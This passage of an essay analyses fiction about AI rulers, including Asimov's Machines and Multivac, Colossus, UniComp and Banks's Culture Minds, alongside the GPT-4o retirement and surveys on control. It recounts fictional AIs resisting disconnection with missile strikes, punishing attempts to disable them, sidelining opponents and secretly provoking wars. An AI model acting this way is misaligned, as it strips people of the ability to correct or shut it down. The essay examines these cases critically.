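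The two of them also pass over the possibility that the Machines make ordinary mistakes. The eastern official says that waste in his region has risen from about 0.001 percent to nearly 0.1 percent while yeast production has grown twentyfold, and that imperfections are to be expected in a more complicated system. The canal once ran short of workers because there weren't enough women in the area and nobody had thought to give the Machine data about the sexes. The northern official describes cotton buyers who grade a bale by feeling a tuft and cannot say how they do it, so there is nothing to enter. Calvin never has to answer any of this because her first step rules out such mistakes, though it depends on Silver, who has just admitted that nobody can check.

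Byerley is also an odd choice of overseer, because in the previous story Calvin comes to believe that he is a robot, though she can never prove it.

Calvin does not mind any of this. The Machines, she says, may be leading humanity towards a pastoral life, complete urbanization or a caste society, and only they know which is best. She would have no grounds for objecting if they were leading it to Huxley's World State. Byerley protests that humanity has lost its say in its own future. She answers that it never had any, since the weather, the economy and the fortunes of war always decided. Her answer has some merit, but the Machines, unlike the weather, identify people who oppose them and arrange for them to lose their jobs.

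### Waiting to be loved

Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) has a much less tactful ruler. Charles Forbin builds a computer, Colossus, to control North America's nuclear missiles so that nobody can start a war in a panic. It finds that the Soviet Union has a similar machine, and the two begin to communicate. When the governments cut the connection, the machines launch missiles until it is restored. Forbin's side secretly tries to disable the warheads, but Colossus finds out and punishes the attempt. At the end, Colossus tells Forbin that people will come to love it, but he does not believe this.

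Colossus doesn't need to hide anything. It can disregard whatever people do, because it expects them to resist until they get used to it. A ruler that counts on future approval can treat any amount of present anger as ignorance, so nothing in its records would ever give it a reason to stop.

Colossus's prediction that people will come to love it might well come true, but that would prove little about whether its rule was justified. Parents who hold a screaming child down for an injection expect to be forgiven, and usually are. But that child grows up among people who can tell it whether the injection was necessary, while the people who come to love Colossus will have grown up under its rule. Their affection would be like Forester's gratitude in Williamson's *The Humanoids*, which readers still interpret differently.

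Jones's sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), is set about five years later, when a sect worships the computer. A secret opposition brings Colossus down with help from Mars, knowing almost nothing about what will replace it, and then discovers that the Martians had their own reasons for helping.

### A rebellion with an entrance exam

In Levin's *This Perfect Day* (1970), a computer called UniComp tells everyone where to live, what work to do and whom to marry. Monthly drug treatments keep people docile. The people, who call themselves the Family, have no war or hunger and hardly any crime. The treatments also kill them at about 62. They believe this is a natural age to die, and the pattern doesn't look suspicious because a few people die at 61 or 63.

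The hero, known as Chip, first notices what the drugs do when a small group of nonconformists teaches him to get a lower dose. The authorities catch the group and treat him back into obedience. Years later an earthquake delays his treatment and his mind clears again. He can compare his mind with and without the full dose only because his treatment was interrupted, just as the Polish clinics could make their comparison only because they switched their software off on certain days.

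He and a woman named Lilac have compared old museum maps with current ones and found that some islands are missing. They guess that other people who resist treatment have escaped there. They find a boat on a beach and sail to Mallorca, which is full of such people, and learn that the state has been steering resisters to the islands all along. Mond also sends misfits to islands in *Brave New World*, but he tells them so, while Levin's exiles think they have escaped.

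Chip then recruits a team to blow up UniComp's cooling system. One of them is an agent, who leads the others at gunpoint into a luxurious underground city. Its residents, the programmers, welcome them. Wei, one of the founders of the system, has arranged for attacks like this one to bring him the boldest and cleverest rebels, and he offers them a share in running the world. As the book blog Mal Warwick on Books points out, UniComp makes no decisions on its own, and most of the programmers came from the Family as Chip did.

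All the programmers learn from each rebellion is who has talent. They don't notice that the most capable people in the Family keep concluding that the Family should not exist. If one of them does notice, he is by then living in comfort and has a lot to lose.

The method's obvious weakness is that it brings the ablest opponents within reach of the computer. Chip joins the programmers and confides in nobody. To convince Wei that he has changed, he even lets them replace his one green eye, which he is proud of, with a brown one. Nine months later a new group of rebels arrives with explosives, which Chip takes and uses to destroy UniComp. Wei, dying, admits that he enjoyed being in control.

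So Wei was not benevolent, unlike the other rulers in these stories. The Family could not have known this, and it had the same peace and plentiful food it would have had under a kinder man with the same computer. Levin ends the novel with Chip flying home to Mallorca by helicopter, before the drugs can have worn off for everyone else, so the reader never learns whether they thank him.

### Fourteen people who wanted freedom

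Asimov's *The Life and Times of Multivac* first appeared in *The New York Times Magazine* in January 1975, and *Creative Computing*, a magazine for computer enthusiasts, later reprinted it. In the story, disasters have killed most of humanity, and computers have rescued the rest. Those computers have merged into one, Multivac, which keeps five million people in perfect comfort with the help of fifty million robots. It also judges crimes more fairly than human courts did. Fourteen people who call themselves the Congress want to be free of it.

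Multivac knows about the Congress and lets its members say whatever they like, because talk makes no difference. It punishes only acts. When one member, Simon Hines, tries to smash a Multivac outlet, the machine bars him from working for two years.

The rule has a drawback for Multivac that Asimov does not spell out. A ruler that let people talk to learn what they thought would be in a good position to correct itself. Multivac does wonder why so many people fail to see that it acts for their good, and says it hasn't finished analysing the question, but it has already decided that the explanation lies with them.

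Ronald Bakst, a former member of the Congress, gives evidence against Hines and loses his friends. He then takes Multivac a mathematical problem about combinations of genes. To get its attention, he says the solution might produce people who are happier to leave decisions to Multivac. It answers that this is good and sets to work.

The Congress puts Bakst on trial for trying to breed a race of contented slaves. He explains that he needed a problem too big for Multivac to solve. Multivac's ethics let nothing stand in the way of human happiness, and it believes people would be happiest if they accepted it. So it has given the breeding problem every spare circuit, and for two months things have gone slightly wrong all over the world. Bakst has also worked out that any network like Multivac must contain at least one point where a single failure will spread until everything stops. He goes to that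 point and pulls a joint apart.

Multivac's error about values is to believe that contentment and acceptance are the same thing, and here a man uses that error against it. He can do so only because Multivac trusts him, and it trusts him because he betrayed his friends.

Bakst announces that he has given everyone their freedom. The fourteen stare at him and say nothing. The story ends with him asking, "Isn't that what you want?"

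Asimov says only that the fourteen seem stupefied. Readers often take their silence as regret, but good news can stupefy people too. He never shows the other five million. Still, Bakst's question raises a real doubt, because the Congress risked nothing by demanding Multivac's removal while Multivac was invulnerable. Now the fourteen have farms and mines to run, and they may have been like the people Elster also wrote about, who want something because they can't have it.

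One member, Noreen, has already answered that worry by telling Bakst that they could run the robots and the farms well enough, and better with practice, and that people would go soft and die out if they never tried. She may be right. But Bakst did not ask her before he acted, and he says nobody can rebuild Multivac. He has overridden five million people for their own good and, like Sledge, made the decision permanent.

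### Customers who wanted their model back

A problem a little like Bakst's came up in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. The company had withdrawn a flattering update to the same model that April. Many users were upset. Some had built their working routines around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that paying subscribers could have the model back.

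OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Some of them protested again, but this time the company did not reverse its decision.

These people objected to losing a system, whereas nearly every rebel in these stories objects to having one. This matters for any plan that depends on switching off a machine that turns out to be harmful, because the people it has harmed may try to stop the shutdown.

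The case is a small one, though, because GPT-4o didn't govern anybody, and the company that decided whether to keep it had subscribers to lose. The protesters were a self-selected minority of ChatGPT's users, and their protests don't show that they had been fooled. Someone who loses a tool that suited them has a reasonable complaint, and some of them may have been better judges of its value to them than OpenAI was. De Brigard's version of the experience machine suggested that some attachment to what one already has is normal. The protests show that many people became attached to an AI system in little more than a year, and that some of them stayed attached after OpenAI had admitted that one version of it flattered them.

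Public opinion surveys seem to suggest the opposite. In two Pew Research Center surveys published in 2025, more than half of American adults said they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and more than half felt they had little or none. The protesters would probably have agreed, because a company had chosen the model they talked to and they wanted to choose it themselves.

The survey answers are weaker evidence of what people would do. People lose nothing by telling a pollster they want more control, just as the Congress lost nothing by demanding Multivac's removal. Control might mean an off switch, a vote or a longer menu of settings, and people who agree on the survey question could disagree about these. The answers are still useful because they come from people who can remember life without these systems. A later survey that found less demand for control would be ambiguous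 without these earlier answers for comparison.

### What a revolt tells an observer

How much an observer can learn from a revolt depends on how the ruler treats its opponents. For example, suppose an observer starts out thinking a government is as likely to be bad as good, then watches it for ten years.

| What the ruler does about opponents | Chance of revolt if the government is bad | Chance of revolt if it is good | Chance that it is bad, after a revolt | Chance that it is bad, after ten quiet years |
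|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them alone | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Sidelines them early, like the Machines | 3% | 0.5% | 86% | 49% |
| Organizes the revolts itself, like Wei | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row both outcomes are informative. A revolt makes the observer much more suspicious, and ten quiet years are reassuring.

If the ruler sidelines its opponents, a revolt is still as strong a sign of bad government as before, but it hardly ever happens. The observer will almost certainly see quiet, which no longer means anything. An observer who doesn't know about the sidelining will still find the quiet reassuring and put the chance of a bad government at 31% when it is 49%.

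Wei's method makes both outcomes poor evidence of how well the Family is governed. People rebel partly because he has left boats and islands missing from the maps for them to find, and they could find these under good or bad government. A person has to be unhappy to go looking, but an observer can't tell how many of the rebels would have got anywhere without Wei's help.

The table does not account for the danger of dissent. People who disobey Colossus risk a missile, so a revolt is stronger evidence of discontent than it would be in a country where rebels go unpunished, and silence is weaker evidence of contentment. Under Multivac talk is safe, so if the five million never complained, that would be some evidence of contentment, while complaints from fourteen people are only weak evidence of discontent.

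An observer therefore needs to know what happens to opponents as well as how many there are. Nobody in "The Evitable Conflict" thinks of following members of the Society for Humanity for a few years and comparing their careers with those of similar executives outside it. If the members did worse, that would not prove Calvin's theory, since they would also do badly if they were saboteurs, as Byerley suspects. If they did no worse, that would be evidence against both theories.

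### Does the ruler have to foresee everything?

These plots require implausibly accurate predictions. Calvin's Machine has to predict exactly how far a particular man will stray next month from its advice about steel, and Wei has to be sure that his rebels will notice the missing islands and find the boat. Real governments are regularly surprised by much larger events, and no amount of data would let a computer predict every decision an angry engineer will make. Rulers like these may therefore be possible only in fiction.

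But a ruler can stay in power without foreseeing everything, as long as it is better informed than the people who want to remove it. The Machines could do without Calvin's second step. If they only identified which executives belonged to the Society and gave them slightly worse advice, some of the wrong people would suffer and some opponents would prosper, but over ten years the Society would still lose most of its influence.

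Conspiracies are also fragile. If a plot needs ten people, and each has a 7% chance of talking carelessly, changing sides or attracting attention, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. With twenty people it is 77%. A ruler that could not predict revolts, but watched everyone and waited, would catch most of the large plots.

On the same figures, a plot by one person has a 93% chance of staying secret. Chip and Bakst both plot alone, although the opposition that brings down Colossus is a group and has help from Mars. After he joins the programmers, Chip tells nobody his plan, and Bakst lets his friends despise him. Secrecy allows them to win, but it also keeps them from finding out whether anyone else wants what they are about to do. A well-informed ruler may be easier to destroy than to replace with something that people have agreed on.

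Information is not always enough, either. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff in 1989, and even more informers, yet the state collapsed within months. The authorities knew who their opponents were, but they depended on border guards, soldiers and factory workers, and on the night of 9 November the guards at the Berlin Wall opened the gates to the crowd. Byerley makes a similar point about the Machines, which cannot force anyone to obey them. Multivac has fifty million robots, which would not have opened the gates. A state that no longer needed its citizens' labour would be closer to Multivac's position than to East Germany's.

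## Banks, 1987 to 2012: a society that may be right to be content

In the stories by Asimov, Jones and Levin, somebody always wants to be rid of the machine, but hardly anybody does in the Culture, a civilization imagined by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks (1954–2013). Machines run the Culture, everybody knows it, and anyone who dislikes the arrangement can leave. Banks wrote nine novels and a book of shorter fiction about the Culture, and he meant readers to think that its people were mostly right to be happy.

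Banks's friend Ken MacLeod, also a science fiction writer, told Liptak in *Interview with Ken MacLeod about Iain M. Banks* that the Culture began with a plot problem. Banks wanted a flawed mercenary to be fighting for a genuinely good society, so he worked out what kind of society he would most like to live in. MacLeod told him it was communism. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Iain M. Banks*, Banks had to choose a character in a novel to live as for a month. He picked a minor one from a Culture book because "it's hard to have a bad time in the Culture". Some heads of AI companies have since praised the Culture as a future worth aiming for.

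Banks decides the facts of his own books, so if he says the machines are kind, they are. But he can't just declare that their subjects would find out if the machines were unkind. That depends on the arrangements he describes, which readers can examine.

### How the Culture works

*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), an essay that MacLeod posted to an internet discussion group at Banks's request, describes the Culture most fully. About nine thousand years ago, seven or eight humanlike species broke away from the states and companies that ruled them and formed a loose federation in space. The Culture now has thirty trillion people. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that spin to produce gravity.

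In the Culture, nobody has to work, and there is no money. Machines do the necessary jobs, and the Culture keeps them too simple to be conscious so that it exploits nobody. Genetic changes give people excellent health, control over pain, and glands that release drugs into the blood on command.

The Minds are conscious AIs far cleverer than any human. A Mind runs each large ship, and one usually runs each Orbital, including its factories, transport and communications. The ships don't need their human passengers, whose status Banks describes as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

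The Culture has manners instead of laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties, or find sarcastic stories about themselves on the network. A murderer is offered treatment and assigned a slap-drone, a robot that follows the murderer for life to prevent a second killing. Anyone can call a vote on any issue, and each human and machine affected has one vote. A supervising machine usually carries out the decision. Voting counts for less on a ship, where "even the most arrogant craft at least pretend to listen" to suggestions from the people on board.

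Minds can watch everything that happens in the places they run, but by convention they do not read anybody's thoughts.

Because the Culture has so few rules, critics have called it liberal, libertarian and anarchist. Norman, in *The Culture of ‘The Culture’*, a doctoral thesis on the series, thinks these critics have overlooked the state because it works so smoothly. The Minds provide health care, higher education, defence, security and total surveillance, and collect no taxes. On this reading they are machine rulers, though very permissive ones.

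### The man who fought for the other side

Banks introduced the Culture through one of its enemies. In *Consider Phlebas* (1987), a shape-changing spy called Horza works for the Idirans, a warlike and deeply religious species fighting the Culture. He doesn't share their faith, and he knows how many people they kill, but he prefers them because they are living creatures who run their own affairs, whereas the Culture's people have left theirs to machines. He also expects the Minds to notice one day how wasteful their humans are.

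Horza's prediction about the Minds has not come true in *Look to Windward* (2000), set eight centuries later. This is weak evidence against Horza, since Banks decided what the Minds would do. Horza's other objection, that people lose something important when they stop running their own lives, would stand even if the Minds stayed kind for ever.

The Idirans murder Horza's old colleagues, and one of them fatally wounds him. But he could have picked the wrong allies and still be right about the Culture. Banks told Roberts (2014) that he had bent over backwards in this book to present the opposite point of view. When she asked whether his writing endorsed the Culture's own view, he said, "Probably too much."

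### The player and his language

Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), is one of the Culture's best board game players, but he is bored with the Culture. He complains that individuals no longer matter, which is why they are safe. Then he cheats in a match, and a drone (one of the Culture's smaller conscious machines) uses the evidence to blackmail him into working for Special Circumstances, the Culture's secret service.

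Special Circumstances sends him to the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that fills its high offices, including the emperor's, by how well people play an enormously complicated game. Gurgeh plays so well that the empire falls apart, as the Minds had hoped. On the last page, the narrator turns out to be the drone that blackmailed him. It had been working for Special Circumstances all along and had gone with him to Azad in disguise.

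The result is probably better for the people of Azad than an invasion would have been, and Gurgeh might have agreed to go if somebody had just asked him. But Banks says that nothing in the Culture is compulsory, and Gurgeh's case shows that this guarantees little when those making the offers are much cleverer than those choosing. Asimov's Machines steer executives in the same way, by allowing for what each man is likely to do.

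The Minds also take an interest in how Gurgeh speaks. Minds designed the Culture's language, Marain. After Gurgeh has spoken the empire's language for a long time, the drone notices his personality changing, as its superiors had warned it might. When he goes back to Marain, he starts to arrange his pieces like the Culture, with authority spread widely across the board. Alan Jacobs, in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* (The New Atlantis, 2009), takes this as a sign that the language trains people in the correct ideology. Banks more or less agreed. He told Roberts that the Culture had wanted a language free from cultural bias that also encouraged people to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, "so not really culturally neutral at all, then".

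The drone suspects that Marain's powers are overrated, but defers to the Minds. The drone may be right, because Gurgeh was living among ambitious and violent people at the time, and they could have changed him whatever language he spoke.

### Readers who don't trust the Minds

Boris the Brave's *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, published in September 2025, deliberately reads the books against their author's intentions. It starts from how alike the Culture's people are. Even Gurgeh, supposedly a misfit, shares nearly all its values. No citizen seems to be a sociopath, and nobody uses the free technology to raise an army of loyal clones, though nothing seems to prevent it. The essay concludes that the Minds control the population, probably by genetic changes and possibly by very subtle propaganda, that they have permanently fixed the values of the founding Minds, and that they keep humans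 as pampered pets.

The Culture's size strengthens the argument about clones. If only one person in a billion wanted a private army, that would be thirty thousand people. Something must be stopping such people or keeping anyone from wanting an army.

Banks had already explained that the Culture diverts its megalomaniacs into elaborate games, some of which occupy entire Orbitals. A Mind that turns out badly can choose redesign, a more limited role or exile. Norman adds that the genetic changes remove antisocial tendencies, and Banks thought real humans would probably need something similar before they could live like this.

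So the essay is right that somebody has shaped the population, but whether that is sinister depends on which traits were changed. If sociopathy makes life worse for the sociopath and for everyone nearby, removing it looks like curing a disease. A civilization that let anybody breed an army would probably not last long, so it has to hold on to some values, if only the value of leaving other people alone.

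The evidence that the Culture is dull and uniform is weaker. Boris the Brave points out that the novels set everything interesting outside the Culture, and refuses on principle to explain this by the needs of a story. But Banks told io9 that nearly all of the Culture's business is peaceful, and that he wrote about the violent parts because they made the most vivid stories. He chose sceptical characters because a book that only praised the place would be boring. Readers therefore see a small and unusual sample, as they would if they knew a country only from its spy thrillers. One of the essay's examples, a ship, did not come from the novels. When a reader asked about it, the author deleted the line and explained that an AI had made the ship up. The rest of the essay's argument doesn't depend on it.

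Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned against treating stories as evidence, argued in 2008 that the Culture's main problem is that the Minds exist at all. He thought most people would prefer to have the same wealth, health and freedom without them, because the Minds have taken over as the main characters. He compared them to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books, who wins the war while the children are officially leading it. He also disliked that the Culture's people never seem to grow into Minds themselves. They play very difficult games, but nothing lasting depends on who wins.

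One reply to Yudkowsky is that the wealth comes from the Minds, so people can't have one without the other. He expected this, and answered that the Minds would then be a drawback to accept for the sake of the wealth. Another reply is that humans alone would have lost the Idiran war. Some people also say they would be delighted to live in the Culture as minor characters. Yudkowsky was describing a preference, and readers who don't share it aren't mistaken.

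Banks raises a version of the question in *Look to Windward*, when Ziller, a composer from another species, asks the Mind of the Orbital where he lives whether it could write music as good as his. The Mind says it could. When Ziller asks why he should bother composing, it answers that people still climb mountains they could fly to the top of. That is a good reason to keep composing, but it is less comforting to somebody who wanted to help decide whether the Culture should go to war.

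### The concert

Ziller's new symphony also provides the best evidence in the books that the Culture's people have not simply learned to want whatever is on offer. Any of the billions of people on the Orbital could hear the first performance in a simulation so good that the designers have to add cues to remind people it isn't real, but they still want to be in the stadium. Seats are scarce, so people get tickets by trading favours, inviting guests they can't stand to dinner or even agreeing to go camping, and the Mind remarks that they have reinvented money.

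Jacobs uses the episode to argue that no society can abolish scarcity. People whose wants had shrunk to fit their circumstances, like those of Elster's fox, would say that the simulation was just as good, as Vashti does about the face on her glowing plate. Banks's characters can tell the difference and make nuisances of themselves over it. They still judge what they get by a standard that the Minds cannot meet for everybody.

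They know about live music, though, because other people on the Orbital are going to hear it. If no one had attended a concert for a thousand years, the demand for tickets might have disappeared. The episode shows that their wants haven't adapted in this case, but it can't show much about experiences that nobody in the Culture has.

### Leaving

The Culture's people would say they were content whether their lives were good or the Minds had made them content, as Mond does with his Betas. A visitor who wanted to know which was true could look at whether people can leave, whether they know how others live, how they vote, whether the rulers admit mistakes, and whether anyone can think in private.

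The Culture does best on the freedom to leave. Just before the Idiran war, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. Those that voted against declared themselves neutral and split off, keeping everything they had and facing no punishment. Banks says that this Peace faction still has millions of ships and hundreds of Orbitals, and that many of its members never came back because the Culture would not give up the future use of force. A full Orbital holds tens of billions of people, so the faction may number in the trillions. In *Excession* (1996), another breakaway group, the Zetetic Elench, travels the galaxy hoping that the species it meets will change it.

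Individuals leave on worse terms. Someone who moves to another civilization loses the Culture's technology, and Contact, the Culture's service for dealing with other societies, makes sure that the newcomer has no great advantage over the locals. Contact also follows anyone who flies off in a private ship to become emperor of a backward planet. These measures are sensible protection for the locals, but they mean that an emigrant gives up centuries of healthy life. Unhappy people may therefore stay, so a low number of departures is weak evidence that people are happy.

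The Peace faction shows how far people could go in breaking with the majority, but it kept its Minds. Someone who emigrates alone escapes the Minds but loses the medicine. Horza and Yudkowsky object to the Minds themselves, and anyone who agrees with them has to give up wealth to live without Minds. That choice may be fair if only Minds can run such an economy. Even so, the number of people who leave doesn't measure how many would rather govern themselves if they could do so without losing anything.

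### People who have seen both

Mill proposed asking people who know both ways of life. Banks's fiction includes several such people, and they disagree. Linter, a member of a Contact mission to Earth in 1977 in the novella *The State of the Art*, likes Earth so much that he stays. He has the ship remove his bodily improvements, takes up Catholicism, and dies in a street attack. SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M* says that Banks openly recommends parts of the Culture as a model for human behaviour in this work, which makes it more interesting that he let a sympathetic character reject them. Ziller, who hates the caste system of his own species, the Chelgrians, chooses to live in the Culture, though he grumbles. Zakalwe, the mercenary in *Use of Weapons* (1990), finds life there idyllic but still says, "I get suspicious when everyone agrees about something."

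Counting opinions among these three would not settle whether the Culture is right to be content, but it matters that they exist. Anyone in the Culture can find out what Linter did and read his reasons, while a Beta in *Brave New World* never talks to anyone like him.

The comparison works only as long as some societies remain different, but the Culture keeps trying to improve them. Jacobs thinks the Culture wants everyone to end up like itself. He compares its foreign policy to George W. Bush's and says the medieval warriors in *Matter* (2008) will become Cultured whether they like it or not. Banks, by contrast, says Contact wants to help other civilizations develop their own potential and avoids turning them into miniature Cultures. Norman sides with Banks, partly because of *Inversions* (1998), in which a woman who seems to be a Culture agent works as a king's doctor and changes his kingdom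 mostly by practising good medicine.

Even on Banks's account, the Culture's success has a drawback that nobody in the books seems to consider. Every society that comes to share its values is one fewer that could point out a mistake in them. At the beginning of *Why the Culture Wins* (Heath, 2017), a friend compares the Culture to the street dogs of Thailand. She says that if dogs of any breed are released there, their descendants will turn into the same universal dog within a couple of generations. If civilizations behave like that, a galaxy full of Cultures would show that societies easily turn into the Culture, but not that anybody was better off.

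### Voting

The most detailed vote in the novels is in *Look to Windward*, where a man wants to build a system of cable cars across a wild part of an Orbital. The Mind there tells him that the area is meant to be wilderness and that he can build it himself, but gives him the factory time to make the parts. He and his volunteers start putting up pylons, and opponents start taking them down. People then vote repeatedly on the matter and on who gets a vote, and the electorate widens from the people living near the pylons to potentially everyone on the Orbital. Eventually he is allowed to finish his line if he promises not to build another.

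A commenter on Boris the Brave's site rightly offered this dispute as proof that people in the Culture do differ. The Mind argued for one side and lost. It also supplied the factory and presumably counted the votes, but nothing suggests that it cheated.

The war vote mattered far more than the one on cable cars, and people and Minds evidently felt free to vote either way. But both votes were about what the Culture should do, and each side could appeal to values that everyone already held. The Peace faction hated violence, and the majority hated what the Idirans would do to the people they conquered. I know of no vote in the novels on whether Minds should run the Orbitals. Anyone could call one, but it would probably fail, and if it passed, a Mind would have to carry it out.

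Minds also act without votes. In *Excession*, a group of them secretly tempts the Affront, a sadistic species, into starting a war so that the Culture will have grounds to crush the Affront. Other Minds become suspicious and the plot comes out. It is reassuring that some Minds were watching the others, but the humans could have done nothing about the plot because hardly any of them knew of it.

### Owning up

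The Culture's worst acknowledged mistake in the series is in the backstory of *Look to Windward*. Contact decided that the Chelgrian caste system was holding that species back and secretly supported a movement for equality. This caused a civil war that killed billions. The Culture then admitted what it had done.

Banks told Roberts that the war was the Culture getting it wrong, and that "at least they admit it". No other machine ruler in these stories does. Multivac blames its critics for failing to appreciate it, and the humanoids never doubt their directive. The Culture adds the lesson to the statistics it uses to plan such operations, which makes the next ones more cautious.

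But the Minds' mistake was in their forecast. They wanted equality for the Chelgrians and misjudged what would happen if they pushed for it. Nobody in the Culture concludes that equality was the wrong aim, and the corrected statistics will help it pursue that aim with fewer deaths. A mistake that kills billions is also hard to hide. The Culture's record of admitting errors is good reason to trust its honesty, but little reason to think it would discover an error in its values, which might cause no deaths and no complaints.

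In the same novel, a Chelgrian veteran comes to the Orbital to kill billions of its people in revenge, and fails. Near the end, the Culture sends a weapon in the shape of a female Chelgrian to kill one of those behind the plot, which it does with extraordinary cruelty in a place where no one will see. Jacobs can't decide whether Banks was being careless or wanted readers to wonder what a malicious Mind would be like. The Culture doesn't seem to count the killing as an error.

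### Thinking in private

Privacy of thought protects discontent before anyone voices it. A ruler that could read minds might notice discontent while it was still a vague feeling and treat it, as the humanoids treat hatred. In a passage Norman quotes from *The Player of Games*, the Culture makes all information free except what is in somebody's head, because "consciousness was private". The thoughts of Minds are also private.

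In *Excession*, the ship *Grey Area* breaks the rule against reading people's minds, and torments one old man with dreams about the genocide he took part in. Other ships despise it and call it by an obscene nickname, but none of them stops it, and Special Circumstances finds it useful for transport. The rule therefore holds because almost every Mind wants to keep it. A human whose thoughts the *Grey Area* had read could appeal only to other Minds, who already disapprove.

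A ruler doesn't need to read minds if it can see and hear nearly everything else. Jacobs says that people can ask a Mind to stop monitoring their conversations and that it appears to do so, at least for a while, but they have to take its word for it. Still, people in the Culture have little reason to hide their feelings. Underhill was afraid of an operation, so he told the humanoid he was happy. In the Culture, an unpopular opinion brings at worst a critical article and fewer dinner invitations, though people who live among the same friends for four centuries may mind that more than we would expect.

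### What a shaped population would not notice

Banks also considered complaints that nobody puts into words. People in the Culture can change sex over about a year by wanting to, so if the society treated one sex better, more and more people would choose to be that sex, and the imbalance would create pressure for change. Similarly, Banks says that if most people spent most of their time drugged, the society would know that something was badly wrong with reality and, he hopes, try to improve it. The World State saw a similar sign when *soma* use rose during its experiment with shorter working hours, and the Controllers responded by keeping the hours long.

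These signals are better than a survey because they come from what people do. They reveal misery, and unfairness if people would rather avoid it, but they miss people who have adapted. Vashti had come to like the sigh in the symphony, so she would not have needed more drugs to sit through it.

A ruler could design its people's language, genes and schooling, and do it well. It could raise them to be curious, outspoken and kind, let them leave, tell them about other societies, hold honest votes, admit its mistakes and never read their minds. It could also, perhaps without meaning to, leave them unable to take one particular question seriously. Such a ruler would pass all these tests and still be wrong, because each test depends on somebody wanting something different, and on that question nobody would.

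The Culture's size offers some protection. If its upbringing failed with only one person in a million, thirty million people would still have unusual opinions and be free to voice them. Mond had islands full of such people. But virtually everyone in the Culture carries its genetic changes, and almost everyone thinks in its language. These influences should fail less randomly than sleep-teaching does, so everyone could overlook the same question.

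The Culture's attitude to death is the most likely example. People there normally live for about 350 to 400 years. They stay in the condition of a person in their twenties for 300 years, then age faster and die. Some instead choose biological immortality, copy their personality into an AI, or sleep until something interesting happens. *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) includes a character who has lived for thousands of years. But most people let themselves die at roughly the usual time, and Banks says it is bad manners there to pretend death is not natural.

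Some readers find these voluntary deaths the most horrifying thing in the books. They argue that a society able to rebuild bodies and write minds into machines could surely cure whatever makes people tired of living, and that we would call it an epidemic if thousands of forty-year-olds killed themselves every year out of boredom. Others answer that no real person has lived to four hundred, and that a society that respects people's minds has to believe them when they say they have had enough.

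The society passes all five tests. People can refuse to die, they know of others who have refused, and nobody stops them from arguing or voting about it. All of this would be true if four centuries were about the right lifespan, but also if the bodies people are born with and the manners they grow up with had led thirty trillion of them to give up most of the life they could have had.

The Culture could investigate this better than any human society, because Banks mentions exceptions to almost everything about it. Not everyone in it speaks Marain, and many people outside it do. Some of its people decline the usual genetic changes. A Mind could find out whether people who grew up with another language and different manners also lose interest in living after four centuries. If they did, the custom would look much less like a product of upbringing, but if they mostly went on living, its defenders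 would have to explain the difference.

The comparison would need groups of people who brought up their children for centuries in ways that the Minds did not choose. Breakaway groups such as the Peace faction might not be different enough, as they share the same ancestry and probably speak the same language. A group inside the Culture would be constrained by its customs, which treat depriving a child of the opportunity for education as mistreatment. People close to the child may step in, usually with the help of the local Mind, to supervise the child's upbringing. This is a good rule that few parents would object to in principle, but it also gives the Minds a say in which upbringings are too strange to continue.

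## Fiction of 1994 to 2012: superintelligence that carries out its instructions

Several of Banks's contemporaries imagined a machine with a precisely stated goal and enough power to rebuild the world around that goal, then worked out what sort of world would follow. Banks himself never shows anybody giving a Mind its orders.

The idea of a machine now usually called a superintelligence came from outside fiction. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leaving human intelligence far behind. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who also taught mathematics, brought the argument to a wider audience in 1993. In fiction, the speed of such a machine gives characters less time to reconsider. Williamson's humanoids spent ten years preparing to take over one planet, and Sledge had time to tour another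 and regret his work. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", the machine outgrows its programmer in about three hours, so he never gets to revise his instructions after seeing the results.

| Story | What the machine has to do | What people agree to | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (Roger Williams, written 1994, online 2002) | Obey Asimov's Three Laws | Nothing, because it acts first | Convincing it that it has done harm |
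| *The Golden Age* (John C. Wright, 2002 to 2003) | Never use force or fraud | Each change to their own lives | A person can reverse some choices, at a price |
| *WALL-E* (Pixar, 2008) | Keep the ship away from Earth | A cruise that their ancestors took | A switch on the autopilot |
| "Failed Utopia #4-2" (Yudkowsky, 2009) | Make people happy, with 107 precautions | Nothing | Requests from 90% of humanity end the machine but leave its work in place |
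| *Friendship Is Optimal* (Iceman, 2012) | Satisfy people's values through friendship and ponies | Moving their minds into a computer | Nothing |

*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a blog post apparently by the pseudonymous Iceman, describes the theory behind stories of this kind. Its main idea is the utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The machine then makes that score as high as it can. The post says that no existing AI system works this way. Developers indeed don't give a current model one sentence to maximize. Anthropic and OpenAI write pages of rules and try to train a model to follow them, though a long document can leave something out just as a short one can. The post also says that none of these systems are agents, which is less accurate now that some carry out long tasks on their own.

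### Harm, choice and an old order

In *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a programmer named Lawrence builds a computer that obeys the Three Laws, which forbid it to let a human being come to harm. The computer discovers how to alter matter directly and heals Caroline, a very old woman dying in hospital. Because the same law applies to everyone else who is dying, it rebuilds the universe so that nobody can die.

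The humanoids locked Underhill's workshop because they couldn't undo every accident, but Prime Intellect can repair any injury, so it lets people do almost anything to themselves. Caroline, young again and bored, becomes famous for elaborate games in which she suffers a violent death and wakes up unhurt. A machine with enough power can therefore drop nearly all the humanoids' prohibitions and still obey a rule against harm. Prime Intellect keeps only the prohibition against dying, and Caroline comes to feel that her life is meaningless without death.

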